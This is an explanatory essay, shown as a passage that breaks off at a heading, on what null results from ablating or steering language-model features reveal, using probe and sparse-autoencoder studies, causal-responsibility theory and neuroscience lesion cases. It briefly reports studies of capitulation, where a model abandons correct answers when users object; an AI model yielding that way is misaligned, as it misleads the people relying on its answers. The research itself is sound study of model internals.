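# What a null steering effect shows about where a model's behavior is located

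## Features, steering and null effects

A language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and uses them to compute which word is likely to come next. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have found that many concepts correspond to particular patterns in the activations, called features. A feature can be a direction in the activations or a unit of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler parts. To learn whether a feature helps cause a behavior, researchers strengthen or remove it while the model runs and watch the output. Often the behavior does not detectably change, which researchers call a null effect.

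In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, to read a string of zeros and ones and report at every position whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the activations, recovered the right answer from the model's late layers about 98% of the time. Jiang then deleted the probe's direction, one layer at a time. The largest average drop in performance at any layer was 3.6 percentage points over four training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4. On that evidence, the model's performance hardly depends on the direction that encodes its answer.

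Parity was still readable after the first deletion, so Jiang fitted a new probe to what remained, deleted that probe's direction too, and repeated this for up to 256 of the 768 available directions. This removed about 71% of the model's accuracy above chance, while deleting as many random directions removed 2.4%. The results varied widely across the four runs, but the model clearly relied on something in those directions, which the first experiment had not shown.

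A null effect like the first one has three possible explanations. The feature may be causally irrelevant, meaning that it makes no difference to the behavior under any combination of interventions in the range considered. In that case, the probe has picked up only a correlate of the answer. Something else in the model may produce the same behavior once the feature is removed, which is redundancy in the broad sense. Or the intervention may have failed because it targeted the wrong direction, was applied in the wrong place or was too weak.

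Jiang gives a toy case in which the last two readings are very similar. The activation holds the answer y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Deleting that copy makes the probe fail but leaves the second copy intact. If the later layers only ever used the second copy, the intervention deleted something they didn't use. If they can use either copy, the second compensated for the loss of the first. The output is unchanged in both cases, and it would also be unchanged if the model didn't use y at all.

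All three readings appear in published work. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) treats high probe accuracy with little change in behavior as a sign that the probe has learned a quirk of the dataset. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the personas that chatbots adopt, found that removing a single feature rarely changed a behavior already known to be tied to it, and concluded that removal understates a feature's role. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) attributes the problem to geometry, since the direction that best detects hallucination differs from the direction that best controls it.

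### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which has 768 numbers in Pythia-160M and several thousand in larger models. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector, so at any depth the vector is a running sum of what the earlier layers contributed, called the residual stream. This matters for null effects because a later layer can add back what an experimenter removed.

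Every layer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the earlier tokens and adds a mixture of their contents to the stream. For the model to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", heads have to bring that name to the last position. The MLP works on each token separately and consists of thousands of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector back to the stream in proportion to the result.

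A linear probe takes an activation vector h and computes the score w·h + b, where w·h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Researchers fit the weights w and the offset b to labelled examples. If the score separates new examples with the concept from new examples without it, the concept is linearly decodable, and w scaled to length one gives the feature's direction v. Another common way to get a direction is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. A probe can score well by memorizing which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers therefore also train probes on random labels, to see how much of the accuracy could come from memorizing. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present in the activations.

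A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, finds candidate features without labels. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, under a penalty that keeps most of the dictionary switched off for any one token:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of one unit, which is usually zero. Researchers look at the texts on which a unit is active and label it with the concept those texts share. The dictionary can split a concept over several units, in which case removing one leaves the others active.

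SAEs can also show what a probe responds to. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and ranked SAE units by how closely they line up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True or False answer is to them. Only 12 units were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing units that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many units were removed. Removing units that only the probe responds to flipped 6%, and removing random units flipped 1%. Because 6% is well above the random rate, the probe-only units seem to be weak causes of the answer rather than irrelevant to it.

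### Steering and ablation

Steering means adding a chosen multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at some layer and token, v is the feature's direction, and the number α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. Directional ablation removes whatever the activation holds along v, which must have length one:

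h' = h − (h·v)v

Taking the dot product of both sides with v gives h'·v = h·v − h·v = 0. The component along v becomes zero on every input, and everything orthogonal to v stays the same. The equivalent operation for an SAE unit subtracts the unit's contribution, f·d. Many researchers apply directional ablation at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for instance, projects one direction out at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can add the component back if it is removed at only one layer.

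Researchers can ablate a head, a neuron or a direction by setting its contribution to zero (zero ablation), to its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or to the value it takes on some other input (resample ablation). Each method tests a different counterfactual, and the reference page *Causal Interventions* warns that a head can look important under one and irrelevant under another.

Zero, mean and resample ablation can set the coordinate along v to very different values. Suppose the coordinate is 6 on prompts that contain the concept and 2 on prompts that don't, with equal numbers of both. Zero ablation sets it to 0 on every prompt, which is below its normal value when the concept is absent. Mean ablation sets it to 4 on every prompt, a value that neither kind of prompt normally has. Resample ablation sets it to 2 or 6 at random on each prompt. Both values occur normally, but about half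 of the prompts that contain the concept will still have a coordinate of 6.

Steering with α = −4 instead lowers both values by 4, from 6 to 2 and from 2 to −2. Prompts with the concept now have the value that prompts without it normally have, while prompts without it drop to a value that the model never meets in normal use. The gap of 4 remains, so a later layer that responds to the difference could still distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Ablation to a fixed value closes the gap, whereas a larger negative α only lowers both values further. In an SAE whose units cannot go below zero, ablation stops at zero, but negative steering continues to negative values that the units never normally take. A change in behavior under strong negative steering may therefore result from abnormal activations and be weak evidence of what removing the feature does, and a null effect under mild negative steering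 may only mean that the distinction survived.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports subtracting multiples of a decoded direction from the activations of a 160-million-parameter model. Accuracy on a forced-choice test fell from 31.7% to 29.7% at a multiple of a half, 29.0% at one, 27.0% at two and 23.0% at four. About two thirds of the total fall came from increasing the multiple beyond one. Subtracting control directions left accuracy roughly unchanged.

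The effect of an ablation depends on the layer as well as the method. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) used mean ablation on the direction that separates Chinese from English in Qwen 3.5-2B. Without intervention, 89% of the characters in the tested outputs were Chinese. Ablation in the early and middle layers left that figure about the same, but ablation at layer 24, the last, reduced it to 17.6%. An experimenter who had tried only layer 10 would have reported a null effect. But ablating at late layers can also cause problems. According to *Centered Ablation* (2026), plain directional ablation at the last layer can have too little effect or make the output collapse, and the direction that best separated the two classes was the least effective one to ablate.

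### What a null is relative to

An intervention has a null effect when the measured behavior does not detectably change. Whether an effect is null depends on the behavior, how it is measured, the set of prompts and the dose, which is how far the intervention moves the feature from its normal value.

Whether an intervention has a null effect depends on what is measured. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reports that ablating a random direction, as a control, changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers but left the behavior under study in place. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed the features that feed a toxicity probe in the model Gemma-2-2B. The probe's score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the most likely next token changed in 0% of cases. This result supports a claim only about the next token. A sentence that quotes an insult in a harassment report may well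 continue with a neutral word whether or not the model has detected the insult, and the test did not measure what the model would write twenty words later.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of SAE features in which ablation had the expected effect for 40% of the features, while activating them where they are normally inactive had the expected effect for 65%. The paper concludes that failing one such test does not show that a feature is causally irrelevant.

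The wording of prompts can create or remove an effect even before anyone intervenes on the model. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, study capitulation, which is when a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Their earlier work used one sentence for each kind of objection and found that a small Llama model gave way far more often to emotional objections than to plain ones, with an odds ratio of 4.0. With five paraphrases of each, the ratio was 0.86 and the difference was no longer significant. An ablation result based on a single wording could mislead for the same reason.

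Steering effects often begin suddenly as strength increases and then reverse. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), adding a language direction at one layer of Qwen3-4B never made the model switch language below a strength of about 30, and nearly always did above it. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), steering with an SAE feature for coffee and health worked at a factor of 5 and broke the output at 8, while other features showed no influence below 10. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and found that the target trait typically grew with strength up to a point and then declined, while the coherence of the answers fell throughout. A null effect can therefore occur because the steering was too weak or too strong.

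Steering strengths from different papers are also hard to compare because they multiply vectors of different lengths. Srivastav therefore also reports the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation, ‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖. This ratio puts edits on one scale, but it doesn't show how much the feature itself normally varies.

Finally, failing to detect an effect is different from showing that it is small. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could make Qwen 2.5 7B recognize medical emergencies that it had missed. A probe distinguished dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. The researchers then clamped the 20 SAE units most associated with danger to the level they reach in cases that the model gets right, and in another run to twice that level. Neither run corrected any of the 79 misses. With zero corrections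 in 79 cases, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) still includes correction rates of up to 4.6%. The researchers attribute the result to compensation by later layers. But clamping random units also changed nothing, and the study had no positive control, which would have checked that the intervention works where an effect is known to exist. The zeros could therefore be explained equally well by an edit too weak to matter.

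Aamir and Bin Adil ablated their capitulation direction in three models. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned for wrong ones fell by 4.8 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B (interval −8.3 to −1.2) and by 2.1 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B (−5.9 to +2.1), and rose by 1.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B (−2.0 to +4.8). They describe the last two ablations as moving nothing. For Llama that is fair within limits, because the interval excludes a fall of 4.8 points, though not one of 1.5. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B rules out much less, since it includes a fall of 4.8 points. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference between the two Qwen models at about one standard error, so the experiment does not distinguish the small model's null from the large model's effect.

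## What removing a feature and adding it can each show

What a null effect shows depends partly on whether the researcher removed or added the feature. A component is necessary for a behavior if the behavior fails without it while the rest of the system keeps running. It is sufficient in a stated context if activating it there produces the behavior. For example, a key is sufficient but not necessary to open a door that another key also opens. A customer's key to a deposit box is necessary but not sufficient if the bank must turn its own key too.

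Researchers test whether a component is necessary by removing it while the behavior is happening, and whether it is sufficient by adding it while the behavior is absent. In a language model, the first test is usually an ablation and the second is usually steering with a positive multiple. If the ablation has no effect, the feature was not necessary on those inputs, and if the steering has no effect, it was not sufficient there at that strength. A component can fail either test and still contribute to the behavior. If either of two keys opens a door, taking one away doesn't keep the door locked, and if a deposit box needs two keys together, one alone won't open it.

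A positive result in one test is also weak evidence about the other. Bernard (2020), in *On Fallacies in Neuroscience*, describes a paper whose experimenters removed a gene and found that a brain injury then killed many more cells. They concluded that the gene's protein protects neurons. Bernard objects that they had no data to support this, because they had shown only what happens without the protein. To claim that the protein can save cells, they would have needed to supply it.

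### Command neurons and the Mauthner cell

Neuroscientists argued about these two tests long before anyone steered a language model. By the 1970s they had found single neurons, mostly in invertebrates, that set off a complete and often complex movement when stimulated, and they called these command neurons. Kupfermann and Weiss pointed out in *The command neuron concept* (1978) that many researchers gave the name to any neuron that evoked some response when stimulated, whatever its role in normal behavior.

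Kupfermann and Weiss proposed that a command neuron must be both necessary and sufficient for starting a behavior. To test this, an experimenter records the neuron during the stimulus and the behavior, removes it to see whether the stimulus still elicits the response, and fires it in its normal pattern to see whether the complete response follows. Because the firing pattern must be normal, a neuron that produces a movement only when it fires far harder than it ever does naturally would not qualify. A feature that changes a model's output only at several times its highest natural value would fail by the same standard.

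A group of neurons can meet the criteria together even if no member meets them alone. Kupfermann and Weiss called such a group a command system. Some members elicit part of the behavior by themselves, while others, which they called modulatory elements, elicit nothing alone but alter what the rest of the group produces. In *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*, Kupfermann and Weiss (1990) recall a modulatory cell from their own laboratory, a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that had looked like an ideal command neuron. Stimulating it never evoked any behavior, because it has little or no effect unless other neurons are active too.

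The Mauthner cell was the hardest case for the definition. Most fish have a pair of these neurons. To escape from danger, a fish bends its body into a C and then straightens, a movement Schuster (2023) describes in detail in *The archerfish predictive C-start*. According to *Principles Governing Locomotion in Vertebrates* (2018), a single impulse in one Mauthner cell usually triggers this movement. Yet when experimenters destroyed the cell, they repeatedly found that the fish still made some rapid escapes. On that evidence, the cell was not necessary for rapid escape, so it was not a command neuron in Kupfermann and Weiss's sense, although *Reticulospinal Systems for Tuning Motor Commands* (2018) still describes it as perhaps the prototype of one.

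The usual explanation was that smaller neurons could do the same work. Liu and Fetcho tested this on the Mauthner cell and two similar neurons in neighboring brain segments (*Laser ablations reveal functional relationships of segmental hindbrain neurons in zebrafish*, 1999). Killing the Mauthner cell alone impaired escapes from a touch to the tail but not from a touch to the head. Killing all three cells eliminated the fastest escapes from both, so the three together looked like a command system.

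Hecker, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *Removing a single neuron in a vertebrate brain*, found a different explanation for the surviving escapes. They destroyed the body of the Mauthner cell in zebrafish larvae and monitored its axon, the long fiber that carries impulses down the spinal cord. The axon survived for a long time without the cell body and could still drive rapid escapes. When they removed the axon too, the rapid escapes that depended on it never came back. Incomplete removal may therefore explain at least some of the null result, which researchers had read for decades as a sign of redundancy.

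Whether the cell is necessary also depends on how narrowly we define the behavior. *Survival and Axonal Outgrowth of the Mauthner Cell Following Spinal Cord Crush* (2021) describes four goldfish in which experimenters destroyed both Mauthner cell bodies and then crushed the spinal cord. The fish showed startle responses again 61 to 253 days after the operation. So some form of startle seems possible without the cells after months of recovery, though it may not match the rapid escapes that Hecker and colleagues measured.

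Later critics objected to the phrase "necessary and sufficient" itself. In formal logic it means that two things always occur together, which removal and stimulation experiments cannot establish. Yoshihara and Yoshihara argued in 2018 that biologists misapply the phrase and that this had helped to discredit command neurons. Gomez-Marin argued in 2017 that even a circuit that passes both tests does not explain the behavior, because the tests show only that the behavior depends on the circuit. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (2017) notes that several studies had found that animals could retrieve memories without the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain involved in memory. If researchers had planned their experiments on those results alone, they might never have discovered that stimulating the dentate gyrus can trigger retrieval. A null result after removing a brain area shows that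 the area is dispensable under the conditions of the experiment, but it may be needed under others.

### Six small circuits

We can work out the exact result of each test in a small circuit of on/off components. In the table, Y is the behavior and A is the feature under test. The removal test starts with A and Y on. The experimenter then switches A off, and the other components respond as they normally would. The addition test starts with everything off, and the experimenter switches A on.

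| Circuit | Remove A while Y is on | Add A while Y is off |
|---|---|---|
| Y = A | Y stops | Y starts |
| Y = A or B | No change, because B keeps Y on | Y starts |
| Y = A and B | Y stops | No change, because B is off |
| Y = A or B, but B is active only when A is silent | No change, because B takes over | Y starts |
| Y = B, and nothing reads A | No change | No change |
| Y = U + A − B, where B copies A | No change, because B falls with A | No change, because B rises with A |

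In the fourth circuit, a single input drives A, and the same input drives B if A is silent. In the last circuit, U is a separate input, and Y is on when the sum is at least 1.

The *Aplysia* neuron behaves like A in the third circuit, since stimulating it has no effect while its partners are silent. The second and fourth circuits give identical results, but a recording of B would distinguish them, because B is active all along in the second, whereas in the fourth it becomes active only after the experimenter removes A.

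The fifth and sixth circuits give a null in both tests, the fifth because A has no route to Y, and the sixth because A raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through B. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy with the same structure as the sixth. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder endangers the hiker but also causes the ducking, so the hiker would have lived with or without the boulder.

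An experimenter can expose the cancellation by holding U and B at 0. Switching A on then raises the sum from 0 to 1, and Y starts. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner give a definition from the philosophy of science that matches this test: X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y while every other variable stays fixed. By that definition, A is a direct cause of Y in the sixth circuit but not in the fifth.

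Redundancy can hide a feature's effect when the feature is added as well as when it is removed, although the table shows this only for removal. Both tests compare Y with A on and Y with A off, but the rest of the circuit is in a different state in each. In Y = A or B, A matters only while B is off. The table's removal test takes place with B on, and its addition test with B off. Removing A on an input where B was off would have stopped Y, and adding A on an input where B was on would have changed nothing, because Y would already have been on.

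### A relevant feature that gives a null both ways

Suppose that a model refuses a request if it concerns explosives (A) and asks for instructions (B), or if the user announces an intention to hurt someone (C). In symbols, Y = (A and B) or C. There are four possible settings of B and C:

| B (asks for instructions) | C (announces harm) | Y with A off | Y with A on |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off |
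| on | off | off | on |
| off | on | on | on |
| on | on | on | on |

A researcher ablates the explosives feature on a prompt with all three properties, and the model still refuses because the user has announced an intention to hurt someone. The researcher then adds the feature to a prompt that asks for an opinion about a film, and the model still answers because the prompt doesn't ask for instructions. Both tests give a null result, yet the feature determines the outcome in the second row, where someone asks how to make a bomb without saying why.

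Removing feature A and adding it can both leave behavior Y unchanged even though A affects Y in some settings. If the other components do not themselves respond to A, this requires at least two of them. Removal has no effect if the other components are in a setting that keeps Y on regardless of A, and addition has no effect if they are in a setting that keeps Y off regardless of A. If B is the only other component, the two null results account for both of its settings, so A never makes a difference. A third component adds settings that neither test covered, and A can matter in those.

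If n other components can each be on or off, they have 2ⁿ possible settings, or 1,048,576 for 20 components. A double null, in which neither removing nor adding the feature changes the behavior, covers two of these settings, or a few more if the researcher varies the prompts. Calling the feature causally irrelevant means claiming that it makes no difference in any of the settings.

### Overdetermination, preemption and degree of responsibility

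Philosophers have long studied the same problem in ordinary events. In a case of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Her throw seems to be the cause, but without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle.

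In the table, Y = A or B is an example of overdetermination, and the circuit in which B activates only when A is inactive is an example of preemption. Mueller argues that ablating one component at a time will systematically miss some causes in both cases. In overdetermination, it can miss all of them. In preemption, Mueller expects it to find the active cause but miss the backup, which has an effect only once the active cause is gone. In the table's version, ablation misses even the active cause because B fully replaces A. The omissions may also be biased, since models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

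Mueller points out that overdetermination can also arise without an exact "or", when a component's response levels off. Suppose the probability of a behavior is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is −3 when A and B are both off and rises by 6 for each one that is on. The probability is then 4.7% with both off, 95.3% with one on, and 99.99% with both on. Removing A while B is on lowers it by less than 5 percentage points, whereas adding A while B is off raises it by about 91. An experiment with a few dozen prompts could easily miss the decrease but would almost certainly detect the increase.

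It is less clear how often this happens in language models. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although researchers had found preemption in attention heads that take over when another head fails. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each component measurably changes the output's strength. If so, measuring the model's output probabilities should reveal many causes that counting changed answers would miss.

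Mueller recommends ablating a component where it is active and injecting it where it is inactive, then counting it as a cause if either intervention has an effect. This would find A in Y = A or B and in Y = A and B. It would miss A in Y = (A and B) or C if the tests started from the first and last rows of the table. Mueller notes that only testing every combination guarantees finding the whole mechanism, but that a large model has too many combinations to test, and therefore suggests using more varied inputs and searches that build up sets of components step by step.

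Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), quantify the idea of a hidden cause. They define k as the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on a variable A. A's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), or 0 if A is not a cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result by switching. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before one more vote matters, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

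When Y = A or B and both components are on, Y depends on A only after one change, switching B off, so k = 1 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. With ten interchangeable components on, nine must be switched off before Y depends on the last one, so each has a degree of 1/10. The measure also applies when the behavior is absent. If A and B are both off, switching A on is enough to start Y, so k = 0 and A's being off has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the absence of Y. These values match the table, where removing a component gave a null result and adding one had an effect.

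In Y = (A and B) or C with everything on, switching C off makes Y depend on A, so A has a degree of 1/2. With everything off, switching B on makes Y depend on A, and the degree is again 1/2. A feature that no other component uses would score 0 in both states. The measure therefore distinguishes A from such a feature, though the two look identical when researchers intervene on one component at a time. Computing it requires knowing the circuit or intervening on several components at once. It also takes a lot of computation, because even in circuits of on/off variables, deciding whether something is a cause at all is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large circuit.

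In cases of preemption, A's degree of responsibility depends on which states we allow. B is already off while A is on. If the experimenter holds B off and removes A, Y stops, so k = 0 and A's degree is 1. But with both A and B off, the circuit is in a state it never reaches by itself. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same choice in the case of Suzy, where such a state would mean that Billy throws accurately and somehow misses. If we rule out such states, we must first stop Billy from throwing, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. Researchers can hold any component of a language model at any value, so they have to decide whether such an abnormal state is fair evidence about normal operation.

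*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this approach with a related test from legal theory, Richard Wright's NESS test. The test counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. In the refusal example, the explosives feature passes when the request also asks for instructions, because the two together are enough to produce a refusal and neither is enough alone.

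### Two studies that tried both

Two studies from 2026 tried both removing and adding the same kind of feature. When Srivastav ablated the Chinese–English direction in Qwen 3.5-2B, most of the text became English only if the ablation was at layer 24, the last layer. Steering toward English worked over a much wider range of layers. At layer 18, with a strength of 2, it reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.3%.

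A control with random directions suggests that the effect of steering depended on the direction used. At layer 18 and a strength of 5, steering toward English left 0.1% Chinese characters, while a random change of the same size left 86.6%. Steering toward Chinese produced 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for the random change. But in some larger Qwen models, random changes also caused substantial drift toward English, so part of a switch to English in those models may come from general disruption.

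Srivastav interprets the direction as causally useful but not strictly necessary, one part of a broader and possibly distributed representation of language. That would fit Y = A or B. But the two interventions also differed in strength. A steering strength of 1 moves the activation by the average distance between Chinese and English. Ablation moved it to the average of a calibration set with equal numbers of Chinese and English sentences, halfway between the two languages. For a typical Chinese prompt, ablation was therefore equivalent to steering toward English at a strength of about 0.5, a quarter of the strength that worked well at layer 18.

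Either redundancy or the smaller dose could explain why ablation failed where steering succeeded. One of Srivastav's sample outputs fits the dose explanation, because a steering strength of 0.5 was enough to turn an English answer into a Chinese one at layer 24, where ablation also worked. But a single example in the opposite direction is not enough to decide between the two explanations. Comparing ablation with steering at a strength of 0.5 at each layer would show how much of the difference remains when the doses match.

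*Many Are My Names*, the study of personas in Gemma-3-4B-IT, relied on steering because ablating single features had rarely changed the behavior in a preliminary check. The researchers give no numbers for this check but offer two explanations. An SAE may split a concept over several units. The model also holds the same information at several tokens, so it can rebuild at one position what was removed at another. They argue that this redundancy does not stop steering from working, because steering adds a signal instead of removing one of its several sources.

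The small circuits support this argument when the behavior is absent and one carrier is enough to produce it. If another carrier has already produced the behavior, adding a second one changes little. If the behavior also needs another component that is inactive, adding the feature may do nothing. The study reduces the first problem by testing every feature on prompts that call for the ordinary assistant, a roleplay persona or a story, because a behavior already present in one kind of prompt is often absent from another.

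The argument is weaker for negative steering, which the study also used. The researchers added or subtracted twice the feature's highest activation in their dataset, at every token. Subtraction suppresses one carrier, as ablation does, so it can also fail when carriers are redundant. Whether it fails depends on how later layers combine the carriers. Suppose A and B each contribute 1 and the behavior occurs when their sum exceeds 0.5. Ablating A leaves a sum of 1, and the behavior continues. Subtracting 2 from A leaves a sum of 0, and the behavior stops. Negative steering succeeds here because it also cancels B's contribution, so its success does not show that A is necessary. If later layers respond to A and B separately, lowering A to −1 does not affect B's contribution, and the behavior continues.

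Such strong steering also raises the risk of false positives. The researchers kept a feature only if another language model, acting as a judge, detected its effect in at least 10 of 12 outputs in at least two of six groups. They then ran the same test on 50 random directions per layer, and 72% passed at the early layer, 60% at the middle layer and 40% at the late layer. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a particular function.

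The kind of effect is more informative. At the early layer, a quarter of the real features that passed made the text more literary and vivid, but none of the 36 random directions that passed did. No random direction at any layer made a persona behave like the default assistant either, but this is weaker evidence because few real features did. If random directions had this effect at the same rates as real features, we would expect only three or four cases among the 86 that passed.

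The study examined two early-layer features that are active when the model writes as a character and mostly inactive when it answers as the assistant. One of them was active in every story and in 4.3% of ordinary assistant samples. Suppressing either feature made the model sound more like an assistant attempting a role than like the character itself, and suppressing both had the strongest effect. This would be consistent with both features contributing to the behavior, but it doesn't show whether the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones. The researchers warn against reading the features as necessary or sufficient for writing in character.

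## Null results from brain lesions and brain stimulation

The Mauthner cell is one of several cases in which neuroscientists later had to reinterpret a null result. Destroying or silencing part of the brain resembles ablation in a language model, and stimulating it with a current resembles steering. Both methods worked in one area of the visual cortex, which makes it a useful benchmark for the harder cases.

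### Area MT and the perception of motion

The middle temporal area, or MT, responds to movement. More than 90% of its neurons are selective for direction, so one neuron fires most when something moves left and another when something moves up. Each neuron responds to a small part of the visual field, and neurons tuned to the same direction lie together in columns.

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments on rhesus monkeys. A monkey watched a patch of dots, some of which moved together while the rest jumped about at random, and then looked at one of two lights to report the direction. The researchers measured the monkey's threshold, the percentage of dots that had to move together for it to answer correctly 82% of the time.

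Newsome and Paré (1988) injected a nerve poison into MT on one side of the brain. The next day, the monkey's motion thresholds were three to eight times as high as before in the half of the visual field that the injected side handles. Thresholds in the other half did not change, and the monkey could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes. So the monkey was alert and could see, and the damage was specific to motion.

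The injection had destroyed only 2–3 square millimeters of cortex, and with daily practice the monkey returned to normal within a week. In another monkey, the researchers destroyed all of MT on one side. That monkey's thresholds improved after the first week but never returned to normal. If the researchers had waited two weeks before testing the monkey with the small lesion, they would have found no deficit.

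Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, ran the opposite test. On half the trials, they passed a weak current through an electrode in MT while the monkey watched the dots. The current made the monkey report the stimulated neurons' preferred direction more often. In two examples, it had the same effect as making another 7.7% and 20.1% of the dots move in that direction. When the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons cover, the effect shrank greatly or disappeared.

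Yet the current had a significant effect at only 30 of the 62 sites. All 62 were in an area that the lesions had shown to matter, and the researchers had chosen places where the preferred direction stayed constant along the electrode's path. They could not tell how it changed to either side of that path, so the current probably sometimes reached columns with other preferences. Stimulating only one site would have given about an even chance of a null result. The evidence for MT comes from the results across all the sites. In 29 of the 30 significant cases, the monkey's choices shifted in the predicted direction. Chance alone would have produced about three significant results, equally likely to go in either direction.

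A later experiment shows how easily a weak intervention on MT could have produced a null result. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used a virus to make MT neurons sensitive to light, then suppressed small clusters with a laser on half of the trials. Activity near the electrode fell by 33% on average. The monkeys' choices shifted away from the neurons' preferred direction, but the shift was clear only when activity fell by more than about 45%. Even then, it was equivalent to changing the motion of only 2.1% of the dots.

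The effect also faded within each session over tens of minutes, and it was mostly absent when the dots stayed on the screen for longer than 350 milliseconds. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that later brain areas adjust how they use the signals from MT. Newsome and colleagues had shown the dots for one or two seconds. An experimenter who used displays that long, suppressed MT this weakly and averaged the results over whole sessions could easily have concluded that MT plays no part in judging motion.

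### Area LIP and decisions

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) comes after MT on the path from the eyes to the control of eye movements. While a monkey judges the dots, the firing rates of LIP neurons gradually rise or fall, and they change faster when the motion is stronger. Many researchers therefore thought that LIP adds up the evidence for a decision.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared MT and LIP in two monkeys. They first measured choice probability, which is how well a neuron's activity predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus stays the same. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. LIP activity predicted the monkeys' choices much better than MT activity did, with an average of 0.70 compared with 0.54.

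They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and used electrodes to confirm that the neurons had stopped firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% over six sessions. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval for LIP, calculated roughly from the published test statistic, runs from a gain of about 2% to a loss of about 9%. This excludes an effect near the size of MT's.

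Katz and colleagues also ran a positive control, a separate task in which two targets flashed on the screen and the monkey could look at either one. With LIP silenced, the monkeys chose the target on the affected side about 9% less often and looked at it less accurately. The drug had therefore changed how LIP contributed to behavior, and the researchers concluded that LIP's decision signals do not appear to be critical for decisions about motion.

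They also looked for compensation, but performance did not change within or across sessions in a way that suggested recovery. In six further experiments, they put both targets on the affected side so that the monkey could rely less on the other hemisphere, and again saw no clear deficit. They acknowledged that other areas might process the same information in parallel and make LIP unnecessary in this task.

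Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, silenced two brain areas in rats that had to add up evidence from sounds. Neurons in both areas track the accumulating evidence, but silencing the frontal area substantially impaired the rats' choices, while silencing the parietal area had little effect.

An area can predict decisions without causing them if it receives the relevant signal from elsewhere. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, studied this in MT and in V4, an area involved in seeing shapes. They silenced local neurons with muscimol, which worsened the monkeys' performance, but the electrodes still picked up voltage changes caused by input from other areas. Changes at 30–70 cycles per second predicted the monkeys' choices almost as well after silencing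 (choice probability 0.521) as before (0.526). At 70–150 cycles per second, choice probability fell from 0.521 to 0.501, about chance. The values are small, but they show that part of an area's decision signal can survive when its own neurons are silenced. A linear probe on a language model can also pick up this kind of signal.

### The deficit that fades

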